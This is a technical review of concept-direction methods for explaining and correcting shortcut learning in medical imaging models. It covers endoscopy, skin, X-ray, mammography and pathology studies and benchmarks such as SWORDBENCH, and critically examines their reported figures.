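Storås and colleagues tested the concepts "polyp" and "instrument" in a network that separates normal from abnormal endoscopy images. The network's accuracy was 95% on held-out images and 88% on 100 images from other collections. They extracted 20 directions for each concept, using 45 images with the concept and 45 without it for each direction. They balanced the sets so that instruments were equally common in images with and without polyps, and polyps were equally common in images with and without instruments. All 20 polyp directions scored 1 for the abnormal class and 0 for the normal class. The instrument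 concept was not significant for either class.

The researchers say they expected the polyp result because every abnormal test image contained a polyp. A simpler explanation for such extreme scores may be that the directions came from the last convolutional layer. After that layer, a standard network of this type only averages over the image and applies a linear head, so each score has to be 0 or 1. The same polyp directions would also score 1 on images without polyps, so the useful evidence is that all 20 directions agreed.

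The instrument result turned out to be misleading. A different method, which produces heatmaps for individual channels, suggested that the network associated instruments with normal images. To check, Storås and colleagues pasted cutouts of the endoscope's insertion tube into images without instruments. Accuracy fell from 94.3% to 78.3% on abnormal images and rose from 94.9% to 96.7% on normal ones. The network seems to treat the tube as a sign that the image is normal. This is probably because the tube is visible when the doctor bends the endoscope back to look behind it, and the training set labels those views as normal. A pasted tube may also hide part of a lesion, so pasting in healthy tissue of the same size would be a useful control.

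Storås and colleagues suggest that the linear classifiers may have estimated the instrument direction poorly. Another possible explanation is that "instrument" is too broad a concept. Instruments marked with the number 20 favoured the abnormal class, unlike the insertion tube, and the network didn't seem to represent bright white instruments as instruments. A single direction averages over all of them, so opposite effects can cancel out.

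Of the five gastroenterologists who reviewed the explanations, three liked the TCAV scores and two didn't. One of those two didn't want any explanations during a procedure. The scores generally matched what the doctors expected. But the doctors expected the network to handle instruments correctly, and it didn't, so their agreement with a score is weak evidence that the score is right. Storås and colleagues conclude that the explanations are not ready for clinical use but can help developers find weaknesses.

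### Ranking thousands of concepts

Nobody has to suspect a particular shortcut before using Visual Concept Ranking. Janizek and colleagues developed this method for multimodal models, which take images and text and reply in text. They used it on OpenFlamingo models asked whether a skin lesion is benign or malignant:

1. A separate vision-language model rates how well each image matches each word in a long list. The list can contain the 20,000 most common English words plus medical terms.
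2. For each word, a linear regression from the multimodal model's activations to these ratings gives a direction.
3. The researchers compute how fast the log-probability of the answer "malignant" rises along each direction, and average this over all images. Unlike the TCAV score, the average takes the size of the effect into account.
4. They repeat the process on resampled images and keep only words whose average differs reliably from zero, with a stricter threshold for longer lists.

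They first tested the method on simple drawings, where they controlled how each feature related to the label during training. Across 800 combinations of feature and trained model, the rankings correlated with the true effects at 0.53. The method failed for position features, such as whether a shape was on the left or right.

A harder test used misleading audit images, as in the example of the auditor whose hospital puts its marker on most of the pneumonia films. One feature appeared mostly with the label "negative" in the training images but mostly with "positive" in the audit images. Visual Concept Ranking gave this feature the correct sign in 92% of 60 trials, compared with 18% for a method that only correlated the feature with the model's outputs. The derivative can therefore be more reliable than correlation when the audit images are misleading. However, these drawings had only two relevant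 features, and plain correlation did slightly better when the training and audit images were similar.

On real skin images, two of the highest-ranked concepts for "malignant" were "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin). These names were wrong. The images that activated the concepts most showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy, so the model could plausibly be using the ink as a shortcut to predict malignancy. At least one of the two concepts was significant for darker skin whether or not the prompt included example images with diagnoses, but for lighter skin only when it did not.

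To test whether a model uses the features it encodes, Janizek and colleagues drew four purple dots on computer-generated pictures of skin. The dots raised the probability of "malignant" in the three situations where the concept ranking predicted an effect, but not in the fourth. For a second model, "neck" and "hair" ranked among the concepts that lowered the probability, and pictures with a face or scalp in the background did lower it.

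These edits are better evidence of use than the derivatives alone, but the pictures contained no lesions. The model may have responded to the dots as if they were moles. Drawing ink beside real lesions would help rule this out. The paper's discussion says that "identical lesions" received lower malignancy predictions on faces and scalps, but its appendix describes the generated skin as lesion-free. The experiments show that the background and the dots change the output, but not how often either would change the diagnosis of a real lesion.

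The method also found a possible shortcut in chest X-rays. One of the top concepts for "abnormal" was "wiring", and the matching images showed pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. The researchers call this an obvious shortcut, but they base this claim on the ranking and the images, not on edited X-rays.

### Concept tracing in Harrison.Rad 1.5

Mall and colleagues made much larger changes to the internal numbers of their company's model, Harrison.Rad 1.5, which drafts radiology reports and is not cleared for clinical use. Their "concept tracing" covers 17 findings on chest X-rays and 24 on X-rays of bones and joints. The method extracts a direction for each finding, tests it on held-out data, compares the directions with one another, and steers the model with them.

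The researchers mainly used the difference of means to look for directions, both in the image information that the language part receives and in the language part's own activations after it had processed the image and the question. On held-out data, the average AUC was 0.873 for the chest findings and 0.895 for the others. The highest values on chest X-rays were for scoliosis (0.999) and overinflated lungs (0.995), and the lowest was for fluid around the lung (0.776). They chose the layer with the strongest result for each finding, which probably makes these figures slightly optimistic. The report's text describes some diffuse findings as being in "the high 0.8s to low 0.9s", but its table lists 0.843 for pneumonia and 0.832 for an enlarged heart.

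The directions overlapped considerably, with an average absolute cosine of 0.335 for chest findings and 0.305 for the others. Mall and colleagues point out that related findings had similar directions, and conclude that the model groups findings as a radiologist would. But directions could also be similar because the findings occur in the same patients. For example, the directions for a breathing tube and a central venous catheter had a cosine of 0.75. The devices sit in different places, but patients in intensive care often have both, so each direction may partly represent intensive care patients. The directions for fractures and for wear of the spine had a cosine of −0.76. This may reflect the difference between injury and ageing, as the researchers suggest, or just the difference between X-rays of limbs and of the spine.

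For the steering test, they took images without a finding and added a multiple of that finding's direction to the activations at every text position. At strength 1, the added vector was as long as the average activation vector, which is a very large change. They then measured the logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) of the first token of the finding's name. If the model uses the direction as intended, adding it should raise this logit and subtracting it should lower the logit. The mean AUCs below are calculated from the report's figures.

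| X-rays | Effect on the logit | Findings | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | Rose when added, fell when subtracted | Pacemaker, overinflated lungs, fluid in the lungs, enlarged heart, scoliosis, pleural thickening, rib fracture, breathing tube | 0.93 |
| Chest | Fell both ways | Consolidation, ground glass opacity, air under the skin, central venous catheter, pneumothorax, lung collapse, fluid around the lung, atelectasis | 0.82 |
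| Bones and joints | Rose when added, fell when subtracted | Soft tissue swelling, kyphosis, degenerative change, osteoarthritis, joint space narrowing, dislocation, subluxation, scoliosis, fracture, comminuted fracture, avulsion fracture | 0.87 |
| Bones and joints | Fell both ways | Spondylolisthesis, spondylosis, spiral fracture, displaced fracture, loose body, joint replacement, joint effusion, sclerotic lesion, lytic lesion, osteopenia, osteomyelitis, bone cyst, ankylosis | 0.92 |

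The logit for pneumonia, the remaining finding, rose by 1.09 at strength 1 but fell by 0.57 at strength 2, so even the sign of the effect depended on the step size.

Detection accuracy did not consistently predict which findings could be steered both ways. On average, these findings were easier to detect than the others on chest X-rays but harder on other X-rays. The directions for a bone cyst (AUC 0.985) and a loose body in a joint (0.999) detected their findings almost perfectly, but adding either one made the model less likely to begin naming the finding. The direction for "fracture" had an AUC of only 0.800 but steered the model both ways.

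Mall and colleagues call the findings that did not respond in both directions "subtractive", and consider the concept directions for these findings dependable for detection and suppression. The evidence for suppression is weak because, for 21 of the 41 findings, the logit fell whether they added or subtracted the direction. A change this large may simply disrupt the model and make any specific word less likely.

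The evidence is stronger for the 19 findings that rose when the researchers added the corresponding direction and fell when they subtracted it. If these directions were meaningless, some findings should have shown the opposite pattern, but none did.

Even for these findings, the test shows only that the direction affects a word, not that the model uses the visual sign to reach a diagnosis. The logit also can't distinguish between findings whose names begin with the same word, such as "pleural thickening" and "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung). The report describes no comparison with random directions of the same length, which would show how much of each fall comes from general disruption. Recording the logits for all 41 findings during each edit would also show whether adding the pacemaker direction raises the logit only for "pacemaker" or also for the names of other devices.

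## Can removing a direction correct a classifier?

Removing a direction can make a classifier rely much less on an artefact. The gains are clearest in experiments where researchers added the artefact themselves, and smaller for artefacts that occur naturally in medical images. The simplest corrections can also severely worsen a model's results on images that never had the artefact.

### Following band-aids through a skin model

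In the ISIC archive, coloured band-aids appear almost only beside benign lesions. A network trained on these images can learn that a band-aid means "benign", and may then miss a melanoma that has one next to it. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, describe a procedure for finding and correcting shortcuts of this kind:

1. **Find the artefact.** The researchers compute how much each channel of the network contributed to the diagnosis of each image, and group images with similar contributions. One outlying group consisted entirely of images with band-aids. A person has to inspect such groups, because an unusual group can also reflect a rare but valid sign.
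2. **Fit its direction.** The images in the group are the first positive examples. The researchers rank the other images by their score along v, check the highest-scoring ones by eye, correct the labels and fit v again. For rulers and pacemakers, the ranking revealed artefacts that the existing labels had missed.
3. **Suppress the direction**, either while the model runs or by retraining it.
4. **Measure the accuracy** on images without the artefact, and again after adding the artefact to every image.

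The first step can fail when a shortcut is very strong. Timestamps that the researchers planted in endoscopy images did not clearly stand out, because the network used them so often that they were part of its normal behaviour.

In the paper that proposed pattern-based directions, Pahde and colleagues carried out the last two steps for band-aids. They cut band-aids out of some photographs and pasted them onto clean ones. VGG-16's accuracy was 83% on the clean photographs and 75% with the band-aids added. After correction, it was 82% and 79%, so the gap shrank from eight points to three. The band-aids lowered the accuracy of three other networks by five to seven points, and correction recovered at most one point. A pasted band-aid can also cover part of the lesion, so a shortcut may not account for all of the lost accuracy.

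These accuracies cover all diagnoses, so they don't show how many melanomas beside a band-aid the network missed before and after the correction. A dermatologist would also want to know that number.

### Four ways to suppress a direction

The earlier example of a mole beside a ruler shows how the methods differ. There, h = (2, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8), and the malignancy score is the first number of h, with a cut-off of 1.0.

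Projection removal sets the score along v to zero, which lowers the malignancy score from 2.0 to 0.8. The head then classifies the lesion as benign, although the same mole without the ruler, with h = (1.4, 0.2), scores 1.4.

Mean replacement, which Anders and colleagues published in 2022, instead sets the score along v to the average for images without the artefact. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, write it as

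h′ = h − (v·h − v·m₋)v

where m₋ is the average representation of those images. If ruler-free photographs score 1.2 along v on average, h becomes (1.52, 0.36). The malignancy score is now 1.52, close to the 1.4 that the clean photograph would receive.

With a linear head, the malignancy scores from these two methods differ by the same amount for every image (0.72 here), so both methods rank the images identically and have the same AUC. The benefit of mean replacement is that the old cut-off still roughly works.

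Conditional suppression changes h only when the image meets some condition. Bareeva and colleagues tested two conditions, separately and together. One is that a detector finds the artefact, and the other is that the model predicts a diagnosis the artefact is known to favour, such as "mole" for band-aids. They also suggest letting a doctor decide case by case.

The fourth method retrains the model. Dreyer and colleagues (2024) add a penalty to the training loss:

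λ(∇f(h)·v)²

This is the squared rate at which the output f changes along v, multiplied by a strength λ. For a linear head with weights w, the rate is w·v. The example head has w = (1, 0), so the rate is 0.6 and its square is 0.36. With w = (0.8, −0.6), the rate would be zero, and the mole would score 1.0 with or without the ruler. Because training continues, the head can also adjust its cut-off and give more weight to other features. The method needs training images and computing time, which the other three mostly avoid.

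### Accuracy before and after

Pahde and colleagues used the retraining penalty to compare SVM directions with pattern-based ones. They planted two shortcuts, adding timestamps to 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019 and brightening 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group. The table gives accuracy when every test image has the artefact. Each cell lists the accuracy of the uncorrected network, then of the network corrected with an SVM direction, then of the network corrected with a pattern-based one.

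| Network | Brighter hand X-rays (planted) | Timestamps on skin (planted) | Band-aids on skin (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 50%, 70%, 75% | 28%, 36%, 69% | 75%, 78%, 79% |
| ResNet-50 | 48%, 55%, 59% | 51%, 68%, 71% | 82%, 83%, 83% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 46%, 75%, 75% | 55%, 65%, 72% | 83%, 83%, 83% |
| Vision transformer | 38%, 48%, 61% | 67%, 61%, 73% | 82%, 82%, 82% |

The pattern-based direction was never worse than the SVM's, and for timestamps in VGG-16 it gave a large improvement where the SVM's gave a small one. It also changed accuracy on clean images by no more than two points in any of the 12 cases, while the SVM direction lowered VGG-16's accuracy on clean hand X-rays from 78% to 69%. We would expect this from the earlier two-entry example, because a penalty along the wrong direction discourages the network from using something other than the artefact.

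The pattern-based direction has a less clear advantage in the vision transformer, where a direction from logistic regression did about as well, with 62% on the bright X-rays and 72% on the timestamps. Many current medical backbones are vision transformers, so the large gain in VGG-16 may not carry over to them.

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues extended the tests to endoscopy and chest X-rays, again with planted artefacts. All their uncorrected ResNet-50 networks relied on the shortcut, and all the corrections raised accuracy on images with the artefact. The methods differed in what they did to clean images:

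| Correction | Skin (black circle) | Endoscopy (timestamp) | Chest (brightness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean replacement on every image | 82% | 83% | 72% |
| Mean replacement under a condition | 87% | 97% | 81% |
| Retraining with the penalty | 86% | 97% | 82% |

On clean endoscopy images, unconditional replacement was 14 points less accurate than either of the other two methods, so the researchers' conclusion that the corrections maintained high accuracy on clean images is too favourable in that case. The conditional version did not always remove the problem either. On images with the artefact, accuracy reached 92% in endoscopy and 76% on chest X-rays, but only 60% on skin, 27 points below the result for clean skin images. Some of that gap may arise because the black circle, which imitates the view through a microscope, hides part of the picture.

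### When the shortcut overlaps with the disease

If an artefact and a disease usually occur together, removing the artefact's direction may also remove evidence of the disease. We can calculate the damage in the earlier example from the ISIC trap set, where malignancy moves h by (3, 0) and a ruler moves it by (0, 2). The head ignores rulers, but the ruler direction v = (0.45, 0.89) partly represents malignancy.

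Removing the projection along this v reduces the effect of malignancy, a valid signal, on the output from 3 to about 2.4. It also creates a shortcut in a model that had none, because adding a ruler now lowers the malignancy output by about 0.8.

Bareeva and colleagues found this kind of overlap in a real skin model. They studied bright reflections, which are associated with one type of benign lesion in ISIC 2019. Clean images varied a lot along v, although mean replacement assumes that they hardly vary. Those with pale skin or white patches scored high, and these features may matter for the diagnosis. The directions for reflections, band-aids and ink markings also overlapped with the directions for several diagnoses.

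Better example images reduce the overlap but do not remove it. When the researchers fitted a pattern-based direction to ordinary photographs with and without reflections, its average cosine with the change caused by adding a reflection was 0.47. Fitting it instead to pairs of the same photograph, with and without an added reflection, raised the cosine to 0.62, still an angle of about 52 degrees.

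Conditional suppression is a partial answer, because it protects images that have no artefact. Each cell in the following table gives the accuracy on clean ISIC 2019 images, then the accuracy after the researchers added a reflection to every image. The corrections target all three artefacts.

| Network | No correction | Every image corrected | Only certain predicted diagnoses | Only if an artefact is detected | Both conditions |
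|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83%, 50% | 61%, 45% | 83%, 60% | 83%, 46% | 83%, 50% |
| VGG-16 | 80%, 20% | 64%, 57% | 78%, 48% | 79%, 28% | 79%, 27% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85%, 58% | 52%, 52% | 79%, 66% | 84%, 60% | 84%, 63% |

Correcting every image lowered accuracy on clean images by 16 to 34 points. EfficientNet-B0's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 82.0 to 8.5. A model that gives every image the same diagnosis and is right 51.5% of the time would also have an F1 of 8.5 when averaged over the eight possible diagnoses, so the corrected network had most likely stopped distinguishing between lesions.

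Both conditions together restored clean accuracy to within about one point of the original. The drawback appears in the second figures, most obviously for VGG-16. All those images had a reflection, so a perfect detector would have triggered the correction every time, but accuracy rose only from 20% to 28%, compared with 57% when the researchers corrected all the images. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions sometimes fail to trigger. They also state that conditional correction consistently beat the uncorrected models, but ResNet-18 did slightly worse than its uncorrected version when the correction depended on detecting an artefact.

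The objection still stands for images that do contain the artefact, because they receive the same edit as before. On photographs with natural artefacts, every correction reduced EfficientNet-B0's accuracy, from 84% to about 60%. The reported percentages are consistent with a group of only 56 photographs, which would mean a fall from 47 correct diagnoses to 33 or 34. The other two networks' accuracy changed little. The fall is hard to interpret because natural artefacts mostly appear beside the lesions they are associated with, where relying on the artefact gives the right diagnosis. Some lost accuracy could therefore mean that the correction worked. Testing this would require photographs in which the association is reversed, such as melanomas with band-aids, and ISIC has very few.

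### Switching off features in a mammography model

An SAE can be used to edit a model one feature at a time, which could do less damage if artefacts and clinical signs have separate features. Nakka (2025) tried this in *Mammo-SAE* on Mammo-CLIP, the model trained on mammograms and reports. The images came from VinDr-Mammo, which has about 20,000 mammograms from 5,000 patients, with labels for masses and suspicious calcifications.

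Nakka trained an SAE with 16,384 features on last-layer vectors from a version of Mammo-CLIP fine-tuned to find suspicious calcifications. He then used the same SAE on the original model and on a version fine-tuned to find masses. Replacing the vectors with the SAE's reconstructions lowered the AUC for masses from 0.856 to 0.855 in the version fine-tuned for that task and from 0.786 to 0.763 in the original. The second drop is slightly larger than the "less than 2%" Nakka gives for all cases.

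To find the features for a sign, he averaged each feature's activation over all positions in all images with the sign, and ranked the features by that average. He made a second ranking from the images without the sign. He then edited the features at every position in two ways:

- He kept the top features from both rankings and set all the others to zero. In several cases, ten features per ranking were enough to restore nearly the original AUC.
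- He set the top features to zero and kept all the others. The AUC dropped sharply once he had switched off more than ten.

The predictions therefore depend on a small part of the dictionary. But the ranking uses average activation, not the difference in activation between images with and without the sign, so a feature that is active in every mammogram can also rank high. Switching off such a feature changes every representation. A useful control would be to switch off randomly chosen features that are equally active.

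Some of the top features responded to irrelevant regions. Feature 15699 marked an area of background and was strongly active whether or not the image contained a suspicious calcification, both before and after fine-tuning. Others responded to the nipple. Fine-tuning made a different feature, 13867, stand out for calcifications.

Nakka concludes that the model partly relies on confounding features, but the group edits do not establish this because they switch the background feature on or off together with the useful ones. A feature that adds the same amount to every image's output can't affect the AUC. Switching off only feature 15699 would test whether the model uses it, and measuring the AUC on mammograms from another hospital would show whether switching it off improves the model.

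The features also differed in how well they located the signs. Nakka describes the alignment for masses as weak, while for calcifications he shows an example in which seven of the top ten features respond inside the marked region. Over the whole test, however, the mass features overlapped more with the radiologists' boxes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ten mass features averaged 0.17 in the fine-tuned model and the ten calcification features averaged 0.11, up from about 0.03 for both before fine-tuning. Calcifications are often tiny, so a heatmap can cover one and still overlap poorly with its box.

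### Scanners and hospitals

A pathology model can learn which scanner or laboratory produced a slide, and use that as a shortcut if patients differ between scanners or laboratories. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such features from a model that predicts whether prostate cancer will return within five years of surgery. All the slides came from one hospital's collection, so the experiment covers differences in scanners and tissue preparation, but not differences between hospitals.

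Two scanners had imaged the same 8,141 tissue samples, so any difference between the two versions comes from the scanner. The researchers trained an SAE with 3,840 features on both versions, fitted a linear classifier to identify the scanner, and ranked the features by their weights in it. They then set the features most typical of scanner B to zero and trained a new linear model to predict relapse, using only scans from scanner A. The table gives the AUC for relapse.

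| Test slides | Original representation | All SAE features | 256 features removed | 3,500 features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 0.682 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.692 |
| Scanner B | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.691 |
| Another part of the prostate | 0.654 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.677 |
| Thin slices | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.586 |
| Thick slices | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.596 |
| Stained for longer | 0.617 | 0.618 | 0.620 | 0.627 |

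On the two scanners, most of the gain came from the SAE, and removing 256 features added less than half a point. Removing 3,500 features helped with three of the four unfamiliar kinds of slide but left performance on thin slices worse than with the original representation. The average AUC across the four rose by about 0.007. This gain is probably overstated, because Witte and colleagues seem to have chosen 3,500 based on the results on these same slides.

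The original model was already as accurate on scanner B as on scanner A, so there was no accuracy gap between scanners to correct. The large losses came from changes in slice thickness and staining, which the researchers did not use to choose the features. Removing 3,500 features also leaves only 340, and a smaller model may simply overfit less. When the researchers measured how strongly the representations grouped by scanner, their method did better than removing features at random. The same comparison for relapse predictions would show whether it matters that the removed features were scanner features.

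For real differences between hospitals, a much simpler edit worked about as well as more elaborate ones. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) used slides of stomach tissue and subtracted each hospital's average representation from all its slides. A classifier that used the 15 most similar slides identified the correct hospital 91.0% of the time before the subtraction and 70.9% afterwards, compared with 52% for always choosing the largest hospital. Two methods that also equalised the spread of the representations removed more of the hospital signal, lowering this accuracy to 58.7% and 57.0%, but gave slightly worse results on the medical task (0.825 and 0.814, compared with 0.827).

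Subtracting a hospital's average shifts all its slides by the same amount and preserves the differences between them, which may be why it did so little harm. It also needs no detector, because each slide's hospital is already known. But it assumes that the hospitals see similar patients. If one treats mostly advanced cancers, its average contains part of the cancer signal, and subtracting that average makes its slides look healthier than they are.

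Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, instead trained a small add-on network to make the hospital unrecognisable, and reports that accuracy on disease was largely preserved. Zhang used two-dimensional plots of the representations to confirm the removal, but such plots can show the hospitals well mixed even when a classifier could still identify the hospital from the full representation.

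### Sex, race and age in chest X-rays

Backbones for chest X-rays also encode patients' sex, race and age. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, removed all three from the representations of CheXpert images with a method called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). For one yes-or-no attribute, it computes

h′ = h − (w·(h − m))δ

where m is the average of all representations, δ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and w is the best linear detector, scaled so that w·δ = 1. The method measures the attribute with the detector and subtracts that amount along the concept's own direction, as in the third edit of the earlier brightness example. It leaves each image with the average amount of the attribute. Afterwards, no linear classifier can recover the attribute from the data used to fit the method.

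Askari and Golnari sampled 15,000 patients and trained classifiers on three backbones. They measured underdiagnosis, the rate at which a classifier labels patients with a disease as healthy. Removing the attributes reduced the differences in underdiagnosis between age groups. The removal did not make it harder to tell whether a patient's images were in the training data, a privacy risk that researchers often attribute to the encoding of these attributes. That risk depended on the classifier's head. On one backbone, an attacker could identify training images with an AUC of 0.907 when the head had a hidden layer and 0.694 when it was linear, although the two heads were about equally accurate.

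The researchers present the erasure as an analysis, not a clinical method. They fitted it to all the sampled patients, including those in the test set, so results could be worse for new patients.

Age is also less clearly a shortcut than a band-aid is. Many heart and lung diseases are more common in older people, and radiologists consider a patient's age when they read an X-ray. Erasing age may therefore remove useful information along with the bias. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that removing demographic information can create new bias.

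Its exploratory experiments on CheXpert also show the limits of a linear method. Nonlinear classifiers recovered demographic information that linear ones had missed, so a head with a hidden layer could still use it. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, accuracy differed little between groups even though the demographic information was easy to recover. A hospital that wants equal error rates should therefore measure them directly, regardless of whether sex or age can be recovered from the representation.

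### Training towards clinical signs instead

All these corrections require someone to know what to remove. Corbetta and colleagues take the opposite approach and push the network towards clinical signs during training. They use their pasted images of retinal lesions to find the concept directions, and add a second term to the training loss:

1 − cos(h, ĥ)

Here ĥ is the part of h that lies in the space spanned by the concept directions. The term is zero if h lies entirely in that space. It penalizes the network for representing an unknown shortcut, but also for representing any valid sign missing from the list of concepts.

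The researchers trained networks to separate healthy eyes from eyes with diabetic disease, then tested them on five other image collections. Removing a direction raised average balanced accuracy on those collections from 57.2% to 58.3%, but lowered accuracy on images like the training ones from 96.8% to 94.7%. The improvement was statistically significant, but both versions were only slightly better than guessing, which would score 50%. An existing method that predicts from concept scores reached 59.8% on the same collections, and combining the two methods gave 61.2%.

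In a separate test, Corbetta and colleagues added artificial markers that matched the diagnosis in the training images, then swapped them in the test images. Their method reduced the damage. Directions from linear classifiers worked better than pattern-based ones, whereas Pahde and colleagues found the reverse for removing artefacts. Corbetta and colleagues suggest that directions which separate images well guide training better. The effect was minimal in the largest network they tried.

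They also found that the extra term gave almost no protection when they chose its strength by accuracy on validation images, because those images contained the same markers and the most accurate networks used them. This problem affects any correction with adjustable settings. They had to take the settings from an experiment on simple drawings, where they knew what the shortcut was.

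## Which extraction methods do best on a common benchmark?

No method is clearly best on skin images. A linear SVM and a method based on a sparse autoencoder had some of the best averages in *SWORDBENCH*, but its medical part covers only four artefacts, too few to rank the leading methods. On everyday photographs, where every altered image had a clean copy, some of the best detectors were poor at undoing an artefact's effect.

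Zaigrajew and colleagues released the benchmark in May 2026. It compares 16 ways of extracting a direction on three frozen, non-medical backbones: DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP (a vision-language model similar to CLIP). Each backbone turns an image into 768 numbers. For each concept, the researchers find v from up to 500 images with the concept and an equal number without it. They then remove v by projection from the representations of new images and measure how the accuracy of a small trained head changes.

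Besides the ISIC trap set, the benchmark uses photographs of faces with 39 labelled attributes, birds on land or water backgrounds, animals in usual and unusual surroundings, and photographs with artificial watermarks or noise.

### What came from language models

This work was modelled on *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for language models. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) scored detection and steering separately for 500 concepts in two versions of Gemma 2, an open language model. To steer, they added a multiple of the concept direction v to the model's activations while it answered a request. Another language model then gave the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so one low rating reduces it sharply.

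Good detectors were often bad at steering. Linear classifiers had an average AUC of 0.940 but a steering score of only 0.098 out of 2. The difference of means detected concepts about as well (0.942) and steered better (0.239). Asking for the concept in the prompt gave a much higher steering score of 0.894. SAE features did poorly on both tests, with an AUC of 0.695 and a steering score of 0.165. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the SAE feature that best detected each concept, the AUC rose to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly to 0.157.

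The SAE result is disputed. The 500 concepts came from machine-written labels for SAE features, so a wrong label counted against the SAE. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) relabelled features using people's topic tags for posts on question-and-answer sites, and kept only the best matches. On several sites, these features steered about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, but less well than prompting. This evidence covers only concepts that a feature already fits, and a hospital that wants to remove the ruler concept can't switch to one that the SAE represents better.

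Zaigrajew and colleagues still scored detection and steering separately and kept several of the methods. They replaced the language model's ratings with a classifier's accuracy. They removed v once from a single vector per image, instead of adding a tuned amount of v at many positions in a text. They added measures of side effects on other concepts and on images without the concept.

### The methods new to this comparison

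Most of the 16 methods are the averages, linear classifiers and SAE variants described earlier. Four others need a short explanation:

- PCA (principal component analysis) finds the direction along which representations vary most, either in all the images or only in those with the concept.
- LAT (linear artificial tomography) pairs each image that has the concept with one that lacks it, scales each difference to length 1, and finds the main direction among these differences. For watermarks and noise, each pair is the same photograph with and without the change. For skin images, the pairs are random.
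- AurA computes an AUC for each of the 768 entries of h separately. The entry's weight in v is 2 × (AUC − 0.5), or zero if its AUC is 0.5 or less.
- S&PTopK selects 16 SAE features that help to predict the concept, fits a second logistic regression to those 16, and uses the resulting weights to add up their encoder rows.

The benchmark effectively covers only 13 different methods, because the difference of means, FastCAV and the pattern-based direction are equivalent here, and the SAE versions of the first two are equivalent to each other. For S&PTopK, PCA and the SAE version of AurA, the researchers tried two variants and reported the better one, which gives these methods a small advantage.

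### Five measures

Two of the measures concern accuracy, written A below. "Clean" images lack the concept, and "edited" means after projection removal.

| Measure | Formula | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | share of pairs with v·h₊ > v·h₋ | 1 |
| Highest similarity | largest v·u, where u is any other concept's direction | low |
| Cross-concept robustness | smallest (AUC of v after removing u) / (AUC of v) | 1 |
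| Collateral damage | A(clean) − A(clean, edited) | 0 |
| Steering disparity | [A(clean) − A(with concept, edited)] / [A(clean) − A(with concept)] | 0 |

In the first row, h₊ is the representation of an image with the concept and h₋ that of an image without it.

For example, suppose a head is 90% accurate on clean photographs and 50% accurate on the same photographs with a watermark. Removing the watermark direction raises accuracy on the watermarked photographs to 80% but lowers accuracy on the clean ones to 88%. The collateral damage is 2 percentage points. The steering disparity is (90 − 80)/(90 − 50) = 0.25, so a quarter of the accuracy lost to the watermark is still missing. A disparity of 1 means the edit did not change accuracy on watermarked photographs, and a disparity above 1 means the edit lowered it.

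The similarity measure is flawed because it treats a similarity of −0.9 as better than 0. Removing v and removing −v are the same edit, so two nearly opposite directions interfere as much as two that nearly coincide. In the bird images, for example, the directions for land and water backgrounds are close to opposites.

Similarity and robustness are also linked by arithmetic. After removing u, the score along v is

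v·(h − (u·h)u) = (v − (v·u)u)·h

If v and u are perpendicular, v·u is zero and the score doesn't change, so the ratio is 1. A method that produces nearly perpendicular directions therefore does well on both measures, and the second result adds little to the first.

Steering disparity requires counterfactual pairs. Without the same photograph in a clean version, the first term of the formula has no proper reference.

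### Why only removal, and only at the last layer?

Adding a concept direction requires choosing a strength α, while projection removal has no setting to tune. Zaigrajew and colleagues found no fair way to choose α. Too large a value harms the model, and the best value differs between concepts and tasks. It can also differ between measures, so a researcher would have to report each measure at its own best strength or combine the measures by some rule. Zaigrajew and colleagues think the harmonic mean in *AXBENCH* could bias the choice of strength.

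Zaigrajew and colleagues also left out more thorough removal methods. One repeats the projection until a linear classifier can no longer find the concept, but it requires choosing the number of repeats and may damage other concepts. Another is LEACE, which Askari and Golnari used on chest X-rays. It requires estimating how all 768 entries vary together, and Zaigrajew and colleagues judged their samples too small for this estimate.

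The choice of a simple edit affects the results, because some of the damage could come from a shift that mean replacement would avoid rather than from the direction itself. The ranking therefore applies to each method combined with this edit.

The benchmark uses the final layer because these backbones compress the image into one vector there, and the head receives only that vector. Editing an earlier layer would require choosing which layer and which patches to edit, and later layers might compensate for the edit (the Hydra effect). Using the final layer avoids both problems, but the benchmark provides no evidence about edits inside the backbone.

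### Results on skin images

The table gives the averages for hair, gel bubbles, rulers and dark corners on DINOv2. The trap set reverses the link between each artefact and malignancy from training to test.

| Method | AUC | Highest similarity | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.91 ± 0.09 | 0.07 ± 0.04 | 1.55 ± 2.26 |
| Difference of means | 0.86 ± 0.07 | 0.50 ± 0.25 | 9.02 ± 6.67 |
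| S&PTopK | 0.87 ± 0.12 | 0.37 ± 0.09 | 0.72 ± 2.03 |
| Two nonlinear classifiers | 0.91 | – | – |

Zaigrajew and colleagues don't state a unit for collateral damage, but it must be percentage points. A difference between two accuracies written as fractions can't exceed 1, and PCA reaches 49.5 on the face photographs. The watermark results confirm this. That test set has 500 photographs, so one extra error is 0.2 percentage points. The smallest values reported there are 0.04, 0.08, 0.20 and 0.40, and one or two extra errors in total across the five runs would average to the first two.

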